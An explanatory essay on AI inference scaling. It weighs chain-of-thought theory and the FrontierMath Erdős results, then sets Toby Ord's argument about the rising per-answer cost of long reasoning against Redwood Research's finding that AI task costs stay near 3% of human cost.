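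Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. This held even when the training data included the intermediate arrangements as hints, which suggests the models lacked sequential computation and not just information. Models that wrote out the steps learned the task well, even with few layers.

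What a transformer can compute also depends on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the chain grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple kind of computer with fixed memory. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results assume a slightly non-standard transformer and an idealised form of attention.

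### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. Li and colleagues designed the chains in their experiments by hand, whereas a reasoning model has to learn which steps are worth writing.

Unlike the simulated circuits, trained models also make mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99.99% of the time and never corrects an error, it has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 steps without one. Long reasoning therefore requires the model to detect and correct its own errors, and how well it does this depends on its training.

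A chain of polynomial length is not enough to solve a problem whose number of steps grows exponentially with its size. The construction in these papers also needs a circuit that already solves the problem. Nobody has a procedure of known length for proving an open conjecture, so we cannot use the theorems to predict how many tokens a proof would take, or whether a given model would ever find one.

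Some evidence from trained models fits the theory. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a logical rule and the results of several trials, and asked which two of up to 16 variables determined the outcome. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to perfect as the number of variables grew. DeepSeek's general model V3 did worse on rules where a single trial rules out few pairs, and it failed almost immediately when it had to answer directly. Responses lengthened in proportion to the number of variables and trials, as one would expect if the tokens were needed to solve the problem.

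But this task has at most 120 pairs to check, and R1 was already near-perfect. Once a chain is long enough to hold the work a problem requires, making it longer adds little. The theory and this experiment are good reason to think that reasoning models can do things that models answering immediately cannot. They provide much less evidence about whether going from a million tokens to a hundred million will help.

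### Open problems in mathematics

Some of the best public evidence for budgets of that kind comes from unsolved mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose those he judged most interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

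GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving problem 74 for $218 and proving problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Sol's price per token was about half Astra's, so $300 bought roughly twice as many tokens with Sol. On these problems, using the better model helped more than doubling the token budget. This fits Brown's view that stronger models make better use of their tokens, and it shows that extra tokens can do little for a model that is not yet good enough.

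Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

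All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. The larger sum paid for longer attempts, more attempts and changes to the agent's set-up, so the two results should not be read as points on a single curve relating spending to capability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves a systematic test of inference scaling to future work.

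Every attempt at problems 74 and 126 succeeded within $300, so extra spending was unnecessary. Every success on the other three problems cost more than $300, so those attempts would have failed under the official limit. Luck also mattered, since Astra failed two out of three attempts on problems 548 and 571.

The cleanest evidence that a bigger budget helps comes from an accounting error in the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged its tokens at Sol's lower rates, and attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. During this run Astra disproved problem 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the official score. With the same set-up and one attempt per problem, Astra solved two problems within $300 and three within about $550. One extra problem is a small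 sample. The model was also shown a misleading figure for its remaining budget, which may have affected how it worked.

The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the money. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, between two and five on each, and solved none. Part of each budget went on writing the argument in Lean, which can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Astra may have found some arguments but lacked the budget to formalise them.

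These failures also did not show the limit of what could be proved. By October 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Without knowing how much computation each proof used, one cannot tell whether OpenAI succeeded through a stronger model, more computation or both.

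### Larger budgets and willing buyers

Longer thinking will keep raising capability only if the gains continue at budgets well beyond those anyone has measured carefully. The Erdős results show that gains can continue past $300 on a few problems, but they do not show a steady rise, and other researchers have found tasks on which longer thinking stops helping or makes results worse. Even a steady rise may be expensive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI's original charts for o1 plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

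Longer thinking also requires someone willing to pay for it. Brown asks what people would spend on new life-saving drugs or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving one of their problems at about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, and suggest that this is modest for an important result. But a buyer can accept 97 failures in 100 attempts only if the successes are easy to recognise. Lean can check proofs at little cost, but a proposed drug still needs laboratory work and clinical trials, which can cost far more than the tokens used to propose it.

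Most questions are worth far less than $10,000, so for ordinary use the view also depends on how fast prices fall. Brown suggests that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. In that case, the most expensive runs would show what everyone could soon afford, even if only a few wealthy buyers could pay for them at first. If prices fall much more slowly, the gains from very long thinking will mostly go to people with unusually valuable problems.

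## The view that gains paid for at every use will slow

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, agrees that longer thinking raises scores, but he worries that, unlike training, it adds to the cost of every answer. If most recent progress came from longer reasoning, he argues, each further step will multiply the cost of an answer again. Progress from added compute will then slow once developers cannot supply more or customers cannot afford it. Ord made this case in a series of essays in 2025 and restated it, more mildly, in early 2026.

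### Equal gains at multiplied cost

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's AIME score, one against training compute and one against inference compute. In a January 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord explained that many people misread the charts as showing steady progress because compute is on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a chart shows logarithmic returns, meaning that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

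Ord reads the inference chart as a rise from about 20% to about 80% for 100 times more compute, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to his work. If the line were perfectly straight, each tenfold increase in compute would add 30 percentage points. The table shows what this would mean for a model whose cheapest answers cost one cent.

| Score | Compute per question | Cost per question | Extra compute for the last 15 points |
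|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | $0.01 | |
| 35% | 3.2 | $0.03 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 10 | $0.10 | 6.8 |
| 65% | 32 | $0.32 | 22 |
| 80% | 100 | $1.00 | 68 |

A model needs three times as much compute to score 80% as to score 65%. No score can exceed 100%, so a real curve bends into an S over a wide enough range. But it is usually straight from about 20% to about 80%, which is most of the benchmark's range.

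Repeated attempts at a problem produce a curve much like o1's. Ord compared o1's chart with results from researchers who had run models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those curves also looked roughly straight between 20% and 80%, so o1's straight line doesn't prove that its thinking is better than repeated guessing. Ord guessed that it was better, since o1 had taken so long to develop, but he thought OpenAI's published data provided little evidence either way.

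He would be more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper line. If a model's line only shifts to the left, the model needs less compute by the same factor at every score, whereas with a steeper line each further gain requires a smaller multiple of compute. In chess programs, for example, alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the outcome, which halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead.

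Comparing models at different budgets can make progress look faster than it is. When OpenAI announced o3, the headline result was a jump from 32% to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are simple for people. The o3 configuration that scored 88% used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 configuration. It cost about $3,000 per task, while Ord points out that an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. Because OpenAI did not test the two models at the same cost, nobody outside the company could tell how much better o3 was for the same money.

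Returns could diminish further when reasoning gets very long. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once (a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol), and beyond that the system has to replace earlier reasoning with a summary. In a more recent comment, Ord guesses that the curves bend to a slightly lower slope at that point, which most published curves do not reach. Running many agents in parallel might then become competitive with running one very long chain of reasoning, although the agents would also have to work from summaries of each other's work.

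Even with logarithmic returns, AI can improve by the same amount every year if the compute available per question grows by the same factor every year. Pre-training also has poor returns. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This follows from the published scaling law, in which prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so halving the error takes about 20 doublings of compute. AI still improved quickly for years because developers kept paying to multiply the compute and could spread the cost over more and more users.

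Ord's argument therefore depends on inference being different, in that more users do not make a long answer cheaper to produce. Cheaper tokens can reduce that cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so how long the cost of long answers remains a burden depends on whether that decline continues.

Customers might also be willing to pay much more for better models. Ben West raised this objection in an online discussion of the essays, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), using two OpenAI charts that showed the company's compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. He argued that capability responds so weakly to compute that revenue would be unlikely to rise in exact proportion to it, and that growing revenue had more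 plausibly paid for the compute. That is a fair criticism of the charts, but it leaves open how much more a better model is worth. West thought it implausible that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, but neither he nor Ord had data on this.

### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score both by improving its answers at a given length and by teaching it to reason productively for longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much each effect had contributed.

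This requires a reasoning model and the model from which its developer trained it. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model from Anthropic, and assumed that it started out as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With test results from Epoch AI, he proceeded as follows:

1. He plotted the reasoning model's scores at several thinking budgets against the output tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis.
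2. He drew a trend line through these points.
3. He added the older model's score at its own, much smaller number of tokens.
4. He measured how far the older model fell below the line. This gap is the gain from training at an equal length of answer. He attributed the remaining rise, along the line to the longest reasoning, to extra tokens.

On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition problems, the older model scored 6 points below the line. Reasoning up to 30 times as long then added 28 points. Ord repeated the analysis on GPQA Diamond and on a mock version of the AIME.

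| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The mock AIME result is the least certain, because the older model scored so low that a straight line is a poor guide to what the reasoning model would score at that length. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found a substantially smaller gain from training than from longer reasoning.

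Anson Ho and Arden Berg had studied the same pair of models two months earlier and attributed about half the improvement to training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, they expressed the improvement as a multiple of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to score for a family of models and used it to find the compute needed to match the reasoning model's score. They then divided that by the ordinary model's compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the result was about 10, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. They separated the effects of training and longer thinking by comparing the model with extended thinking on and off. If the total is 10, each contributed a factor of about three.

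The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. In that mode, it still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg attributed all of its improvement to training, though they mentioned the longer answers as a source of uncertainty. Ord attributed the effect of the longer answers to inference.

By Ord's numbers, if using 30 times as many tokens adds 28 points on MATH level 5, using two to three times as many adds roughly 6 to 9. Attributing those 6 to 9 points to training would raise training's share of the gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is close to Ho and Berg's estimate. The remaining difference may come from measuring gains in percentage points, since a percentage point corresponds to different multiples of compute on different parts of the curve.

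Neither analysis can confirm that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point for 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg inferred it from Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet. Ord argues that an error here would only strengthen his conclusion, because he would have credited reinforcement learning with any gains from other improvements in 3.7 Sonnet. That is true if those improvements raised scores equally at every reasoning length. But if a better starting model also made better use of long reasoning, some of the 28 points came from its training.

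A more basic problem with Ord's split is that the older model would probably not have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because nobody had trained it to use such long reasoning well. That gain needed both the training and the tokens. Ord measured the effect of training at the older model's short length, which attributes the whole joint effect to the tokens. If he could have compared the two models at the longer length, training might have accounted for most of the gain. His split is therefore a good guide to how much of the improvement a customer loses by paying only for short answers, but not to how much of it developers could have achieved without reinforcement learning.

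The result also covers only one pair of models, from 2024 and early 2025, on three tests with easily checked answers. Ord wanted to extend it to other companies and later generations of reasoning models. He noted that outsiders would struggle to do so because each new public model also contains improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning, and these would make the training gain look too large.

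Researchers can avoid this problem by training open models themselves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. They varied the number of attempts and not the length of each, so their experiment does not repeat Ord's, but it shows what the training changed. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the larger model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its responses followed a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question.

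The trained models usually did better with one attempt, particularly in mathematics, but the original models often solved more problems with 1,024 attempts. Exceptions included BoxNet, a puzzle that the original 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved. Training raised success on it from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The more common pattern suggests that, in small models at least, training often makes the model choose a good approach sooner. This can save inference compute, because a user needs fewer attempts to get a right answer.

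### Where the 10,000-fold figure comes from

If training has so far produced only small gains when reasoning length is held equal, developers could try to get larger ones with much more reinforcement learning. Ord thinks this would be extremely expensive, based on the slopes of the two o1 charts.

On the training chart, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to about 66%. That is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase, compared with 30 on the inference chart. Ord rounds the training slope to half the inference slope, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much training compute (about 4,300 times without the rounding). By Ord's rule, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as generating three times as many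 tokens.

He checked this against later models. OpenAI's training curve for o3 continues the one for o1, and the score on it rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps, or 15.5 points per step. Comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5 at equal numbers of tokens also roughly fit the rule. But those comparisons include every other improvement between the models, so they could overstate the effect of reinforcement learning.

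Poor returns did not matter much at first because reinforcement learning was such a small part of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). If a developer starts at 1%, the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only 9%. The second raises it by 82%, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, all three increases bring the same gain. The early gains therefore needed little extra compute, and a developer cannot repeat them with so small an increase.

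Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also agrees that training makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000 figure weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few data points, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap, and that better algorithms, tasks and training environments have probably improved the returns since.

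Ord's figure is very sensitive to the training slope. If that slope doubled, it would equal the inference slope, and the figure would drop from 10,000 to 100. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. These experiments show that the slope can change a great deal, but Epoch AI acknowledges that they used much less compute than o1 and o3, so they don't establish the slope for a leading model.

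Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the subject, mostly with a model of eight billion parameters. They describe the pass rate R after an amount of training compute C with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

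Some of their results weaken Ord's claim. Changes to the training method altered both the steepness and the ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A slope from one model in 2024 therefore cannot be assumed to apply to later models.

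Other results support Ord. For a given model and set of training problems, the gains from more compute eventually shrink to almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues also found that allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens during training, instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. This fits his view that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning.

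Extrapolating far along any of these curves is risky. Cheng and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect either a straight line or an S-curve on a logarithmic axis over a limited range. When they used the early part of training to predict the later part, the accuracy varied with the training data and the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues' accurate predictions were mostly for mathematics problems similar to those in training. An estimate that extends one exam's results over a 10,000-fold range is much less reliable.

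Models seem to be getting rapidly better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, without writing anything down. Epoch AI sees this as another reason to doubt that progress now comes only from longer thinking. The improvement does not appear to come from reinforcement learning, and it may require larger models, which cost more per token. But it could allow future models to solve in a few tokens problems that now take a long chain of reasoning.

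### The forecast of a weaker tailwind

By February 2026, Ord had settled on a fairly moderate forecast. In Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread, he described adding more chips as a "tail-wind" that has driven much of AI progress since 2020. He predicted that its strength would halve, though he did not mean that AI would advance at half the speed. When West asked whether the effect would halve again with each generation, Ord said that it would not follow such a simple rule, and that scaling would become "maybe half as big a deal". AI researchers would then matter more to a company's success, relative to the number of chips it owns.

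He also acknowledged that he could be wrong, since a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones run out, as reasoning did when pre-training slowed. He expected developers to keep spending on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference together, and he thought reinforcement learning could still grow tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

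Ord warned that benchmarks might hide some of the slowdown. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that have checkable answers and that companies care enough about to train on, so progress on other tasks may be slower than on benchmarks. Scores on a test that ignores cost can also keep rising because developers spend more on each task. Ord has argued separately that the cost of running agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

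Capability growth sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. This fits Ord's view, since a one-time move to long reasoning would produce a temporary burst of growth, but it fits equally well with the view that reasoning has permanently raised the rate of progress. The two views differ about what happens once inference budgets are large.

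One starting point of Ord's October 2025 essay, that pre-training scaling had stalled, looks weaker now that OpenAI has built GPT-5.5 on a new, larger pre-training run. Ord had partly anticipated this by February, when he suggested that developers would return to pre-training for whatever further gains it could provide.

Progress has not appeared to slow in 2026 either, at least in mathematics. In late November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. The proof originally took 17.4 million lines of Lean, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000. But Ord's argument also implies that mathematics should see the largest gains, because a computer can check the answers and a single success can justify a very large bill.

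He dated the main slowdown to 2027 or later, so his forecast has not yet been properly tested, and the overall pace of progress may not test it clearly. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. That speed-up could hide a fall in the returns to compute. A slowdown could also be mistaken for falling returns, because companies now sometimes hold back on purpose. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on Astra.

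Comparing successive models at the same cost per task would be a better test, because a newer model's lead could not then come from higher spending on inference. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Erdős problems, at the same spending limit, is a small example. But it rests on only two solved problems, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than pre-training or other changes.

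## The view that bills rise because tasks get longer

A company that switches an AI agent from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks will pay more per task, but it would also have paid a person ten times as much. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspects that longer tasks account for most of the recent growth in inference costs. He argued this in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), partly in reply to Ord. If he is right, bills can keep growing for years without AI becoming more expensive relative to human labour.

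### Cost as a share of human cost

Greenblatt's argument goes as follows:

1. The inference cost of a task can rise because the task is bigger, or because the model uses more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task.
2. Bigger tasks cost more when people do them too, so a bill that grows in step with task size leaves AI as good a bargain as before.
3. Spending more relative to human cost is different, because developers can do it only until AI costs as much as a person. The gain from it comes once.
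4. The figure to watch is therefore AI cost as a share of human cost. If a new model can do longer tasks at the same low share, the next model might do so again.

Many authors use "inference scaling" for any gain from extra compute on a task. Greenblatt uses it only for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of what a human would cost to do the same task, so he does not count gains from a model doing longer tasks at the same fraction.

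He illustrates this by plotting budget against time horizon on logarithmic axes, using made-up data. The human curve is a straight line because a task twice as long costs twice as much in wages. A model's curve starts out roughly parallel to the human line but at a much lower cost. At some task length it bends, and beyond that each further gain in time horizon takes much more compute. A more capable model's curve is at a slightly lower cost and stays straight up to longer tasks.

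When Greenblatt plots the same curves against share of human cost, the straight part becomes almost vertical. Suppose an old model can do tasks of up to one hour at 3% of human cost, and a new one can do tasks of up to ten hours at 3%. The bill for the longest task has grown tenfold, but its share of human cost is the same. Suppose instead that the new model can reach ten hours only at 60% of human cost. This second case is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense, and another twentyfold rise in the share would make AI labour cost twelve times as much as human labour.

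Costs can climb quickly past the bend. Greenblatt expects that in some fields, especially those where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the time horizon. A person's cost only doubles when the task is twice as long, so each doubling quadruples the model's cost as a share of human cost. A model that starts at 3% of human cost would rise to 12%, 48% and then 192%, so it would cost more than a person before its horizon had grown eightfold.

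Greenblatt suspects that the curves moved mostly upwards in 2025. He makes an exception for some of the advances behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably came from using much more compute relative to human cost.

### The 3% result

Redwood Research also published a test of the idea, using frontier models' results on METR's tasks. The test compared the inference cost of a successful AI attempt with what a person would charge for the same task. At the models' 50% time horizons, the AI cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this ratio did not rise as the models became more capable.

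At $120 an hour, a person would charge $1,200 for a ten-hour task. A successful AI attempt at 3% of the human cost would be $36. If a later model has a 100-hour horizon and the same cost ratio, a successful attempt at a 100-hour task would cost $360, compared with $12,000 for a person. Customers would pay ten times as much per task but still save 97% of the human cost on each success.

But at the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail. A standard correction, called cost-of-pass, divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds (METR, 2026). If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a success on the ten-hour task costs $72, or 6% of the human price.

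That correction assumes that failure is random, so a customer who keeps retrying a task will eventually succeed. But a model might always solve the same half of the tasks of a given length and never solve the rest. Retrying would then be useless, and a person would have to do the remaining tasks.

Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. METR's tasks mostly have automatic scoring, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) acknowledges that realistic tasks rarely do. Suppose an engineer spends an hour checking the result of the ten-hour task and does the whole task herself if the AI has failed. The expected cost is $36 for the AI, $120 for the check and $600 for the half of cases in which she does the work. The total is $756, or 63% of the human price, and inference makes up less than 5% of that total. Raising the success rate to 80% would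 save $360, ten times as much as making the AI free.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional work from OpenAI, analyses a similar arrangement. An expert reviews a model's output, tries the model again if the output is unsatisfactory, and does the task without it if no attempt is good enough. On 220 tasks, frontier models showed the potential to save time and money even with the review and rework included. The cost estimates cover only OpenAI's models and come from modelled scenarios, so they do not show what companies saved in practice.

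### Ord's hourly costs

Ord accepts much the same measure. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, he wrote that if the length of agents' tasks and the cost of doing them both tripled each year, AI would stay at the same multiple of human cost. He feared that costs were growing faster than that. Over seven years, the number of parameters in the largest models had grown about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Large efficiency gains had offset some of this growth, but few people had checked how much.

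He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of using it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need for that task. If the task would take a person two hours and costs $20 in tokens, the model's hourly cost is $10, however quickly the model finishes.

METR could not simply give him the figures. It runs each model until its performance stops improving, sometimes far beyond that point, so the total bill can be much higher than necessary. Ord worked instead from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He marked two points on each curve:

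- The sweet spot is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Up to there, a 10% increase in spending raises the time horizon by more than 10%. Beyond it, the returns diminish.
- The saturation point is where a 10% increase in spending raises the time horizon by only 1%. Ord chose this threshold, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary, to mark the start of the plateau.

The table gives his main figures, with each hourly cost also expressed as a share of the chart's $120 for a human software engineer.

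| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 90-minute tasks, its full horizon | $350 | 292% |

GPT-5's two entries imply a total cost of about $10 for a task that would take a person 45 minutes and $240 for one that would take two hours. That is about 25 times the cost for a task less than three times as long.

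Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend resulted partly from unsustainable spending. If so, AI would first become able to do a task at an impractical price, and real-world use would fall increasingly far behind the trend.

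### Where the two analyses part

Redwood's 3% is $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate. That is well within the range Ord found for Grok 4, but far below what he found for GPT-5 and o3 at their longest horizons. Redwood and Ord probably disagree mostly because they priced different things.

Redwood's ratio uses the cost of successful attempts, while Ord uses the budget at which a model reaches its longest horizon. These figures can differ greatly, because most successes may need little spending while a few need a very large budget. In a hypothetical case, a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks, with a limit of $420 per attempt. Forty-eight attempts succeed at $20 each, two succeed at $420 each, and the other 50 reach the limit and fail.

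| What is priced | Cost | Share of the $1,200 human price |
|---|---|---|
| The average successful attempt | $36 | 3% |
| The budget that gives a 50% success rate | $420 | 35% |
| All spending, divided by the number of successes | $456 | 38% |
| The extra spending beyond a $20 limit, per extra success | $10,400 | 867% |

All four figures describe the same model on the same tasks. Redwood would report 3%, and Ord's method would give 35%. A sensible customer would set the limit at $20 and accept a 48% success rate, so the high price of the last two successes would have almost no practical effect. But that price would matter to anyone who uses a plateau score to judge what AI can do cheaply.

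Ord's figures for GPT-5 suggest a larger practical effect than in this example. The model could do two-hour tasks at the human price, but only 45-minute tasks at 11% of that price. Kwa and colleagues measured a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate horizons take about ten months to grow from 45 minutes to two hours. Cheap AI labour would therefore run about ten months behind the headline trend. A constant delay would not slow progress, so Ord's forecast depends on the delay growing with each generation of models. A single chart with one curve per model is weak evidence for that.

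Ord does not count failed attempts in full either. He points out that $350 an hour is a lot for an agent that fails half the time, but he does not divide the cost by the success rate. Doing so would double both his figures and Redwood's at the 50% horizon. This omission doesn't explain why the two analyses disagree about the trend, unless failed attempts are becoming more expensive relative to successful ones, which we can't tell from the cost of successes alone.

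The choice of models also matters. Ord's chart ends with GPT-5, from August 2025, and shows the highest costs for OpenAI's models. METR estimated those costs from o1's, and Ord suspected the true figures might be several times lower. In a later METR chart that measures tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller, though longer horizons still went with more tokens. Ord also compared models by time horizon rather than release date. Grok 4, from 2025, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, had the same sweet-spot cost, which does not look like a steady rise over time.

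David Rein, a researcher at METR, took a position between the two in an AXRP podcast interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). He said cost was not yet among METR's main concerns because running models on its tasks was still much cheaper than paying people. But he fully expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of inference compute.

Redwood's result is the better evidence of what drove progress up to early 2026, because it measures the ratio directly across models of increasing capability. Ord's analysis shows how steeply costs rise when someone pushes a given model to its limit, which an average over successes can hide.

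### How many tokens a longer task needs

Greenblatt's argument requires inference costs to grow roughly in proportion to the time tasks take humans, at least until the curve bends. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, tested something close to this in *More compute, more capability*. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any observed agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks, attempted by 20 models from March 2023 to December 2025, and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, attempted by 11 models from April 2025 to April 2026.

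The number of tokens was proportional to a power of human time, with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times longer would take about five times as many tokens with an exponent of 0.7, and ten times as many with an exponent of 1.0. Tokens per hour of human work therefore fall by about half or stay the same. If the price per token doesn't change, a model that can do a one-hour task at 3% of human cost could do a ten-hour task at between 1.5% and 3%.

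This supports Greenblatt's view that longer tasks need more compute for the same reason they need more human work. But AISI cautions that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that the pattern may not hold outside software and cybersecurity or for future models.

Using the cheapest successful run on each task also affects the slope. Short tasks have usually been solved many times, so they have more chances of an unusually cheap run, which makes the curve look steeper than it is. Tasks that no agent solved are left out, and if those are mostly long tasks that would need a huge number of tokens, the curve looks too shallow.

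AISI also gives a rule of thumb that does not fit its own exponent. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1.0 or less, token use should grow at most 60-fold, but the rule implies about a thousandfold increase. If the rule were accurate, costs would grow much faster than human time, as Ord feared. It is probably just a loose summary, and it is a poor basis for forecasting the cost of week-long tasks.

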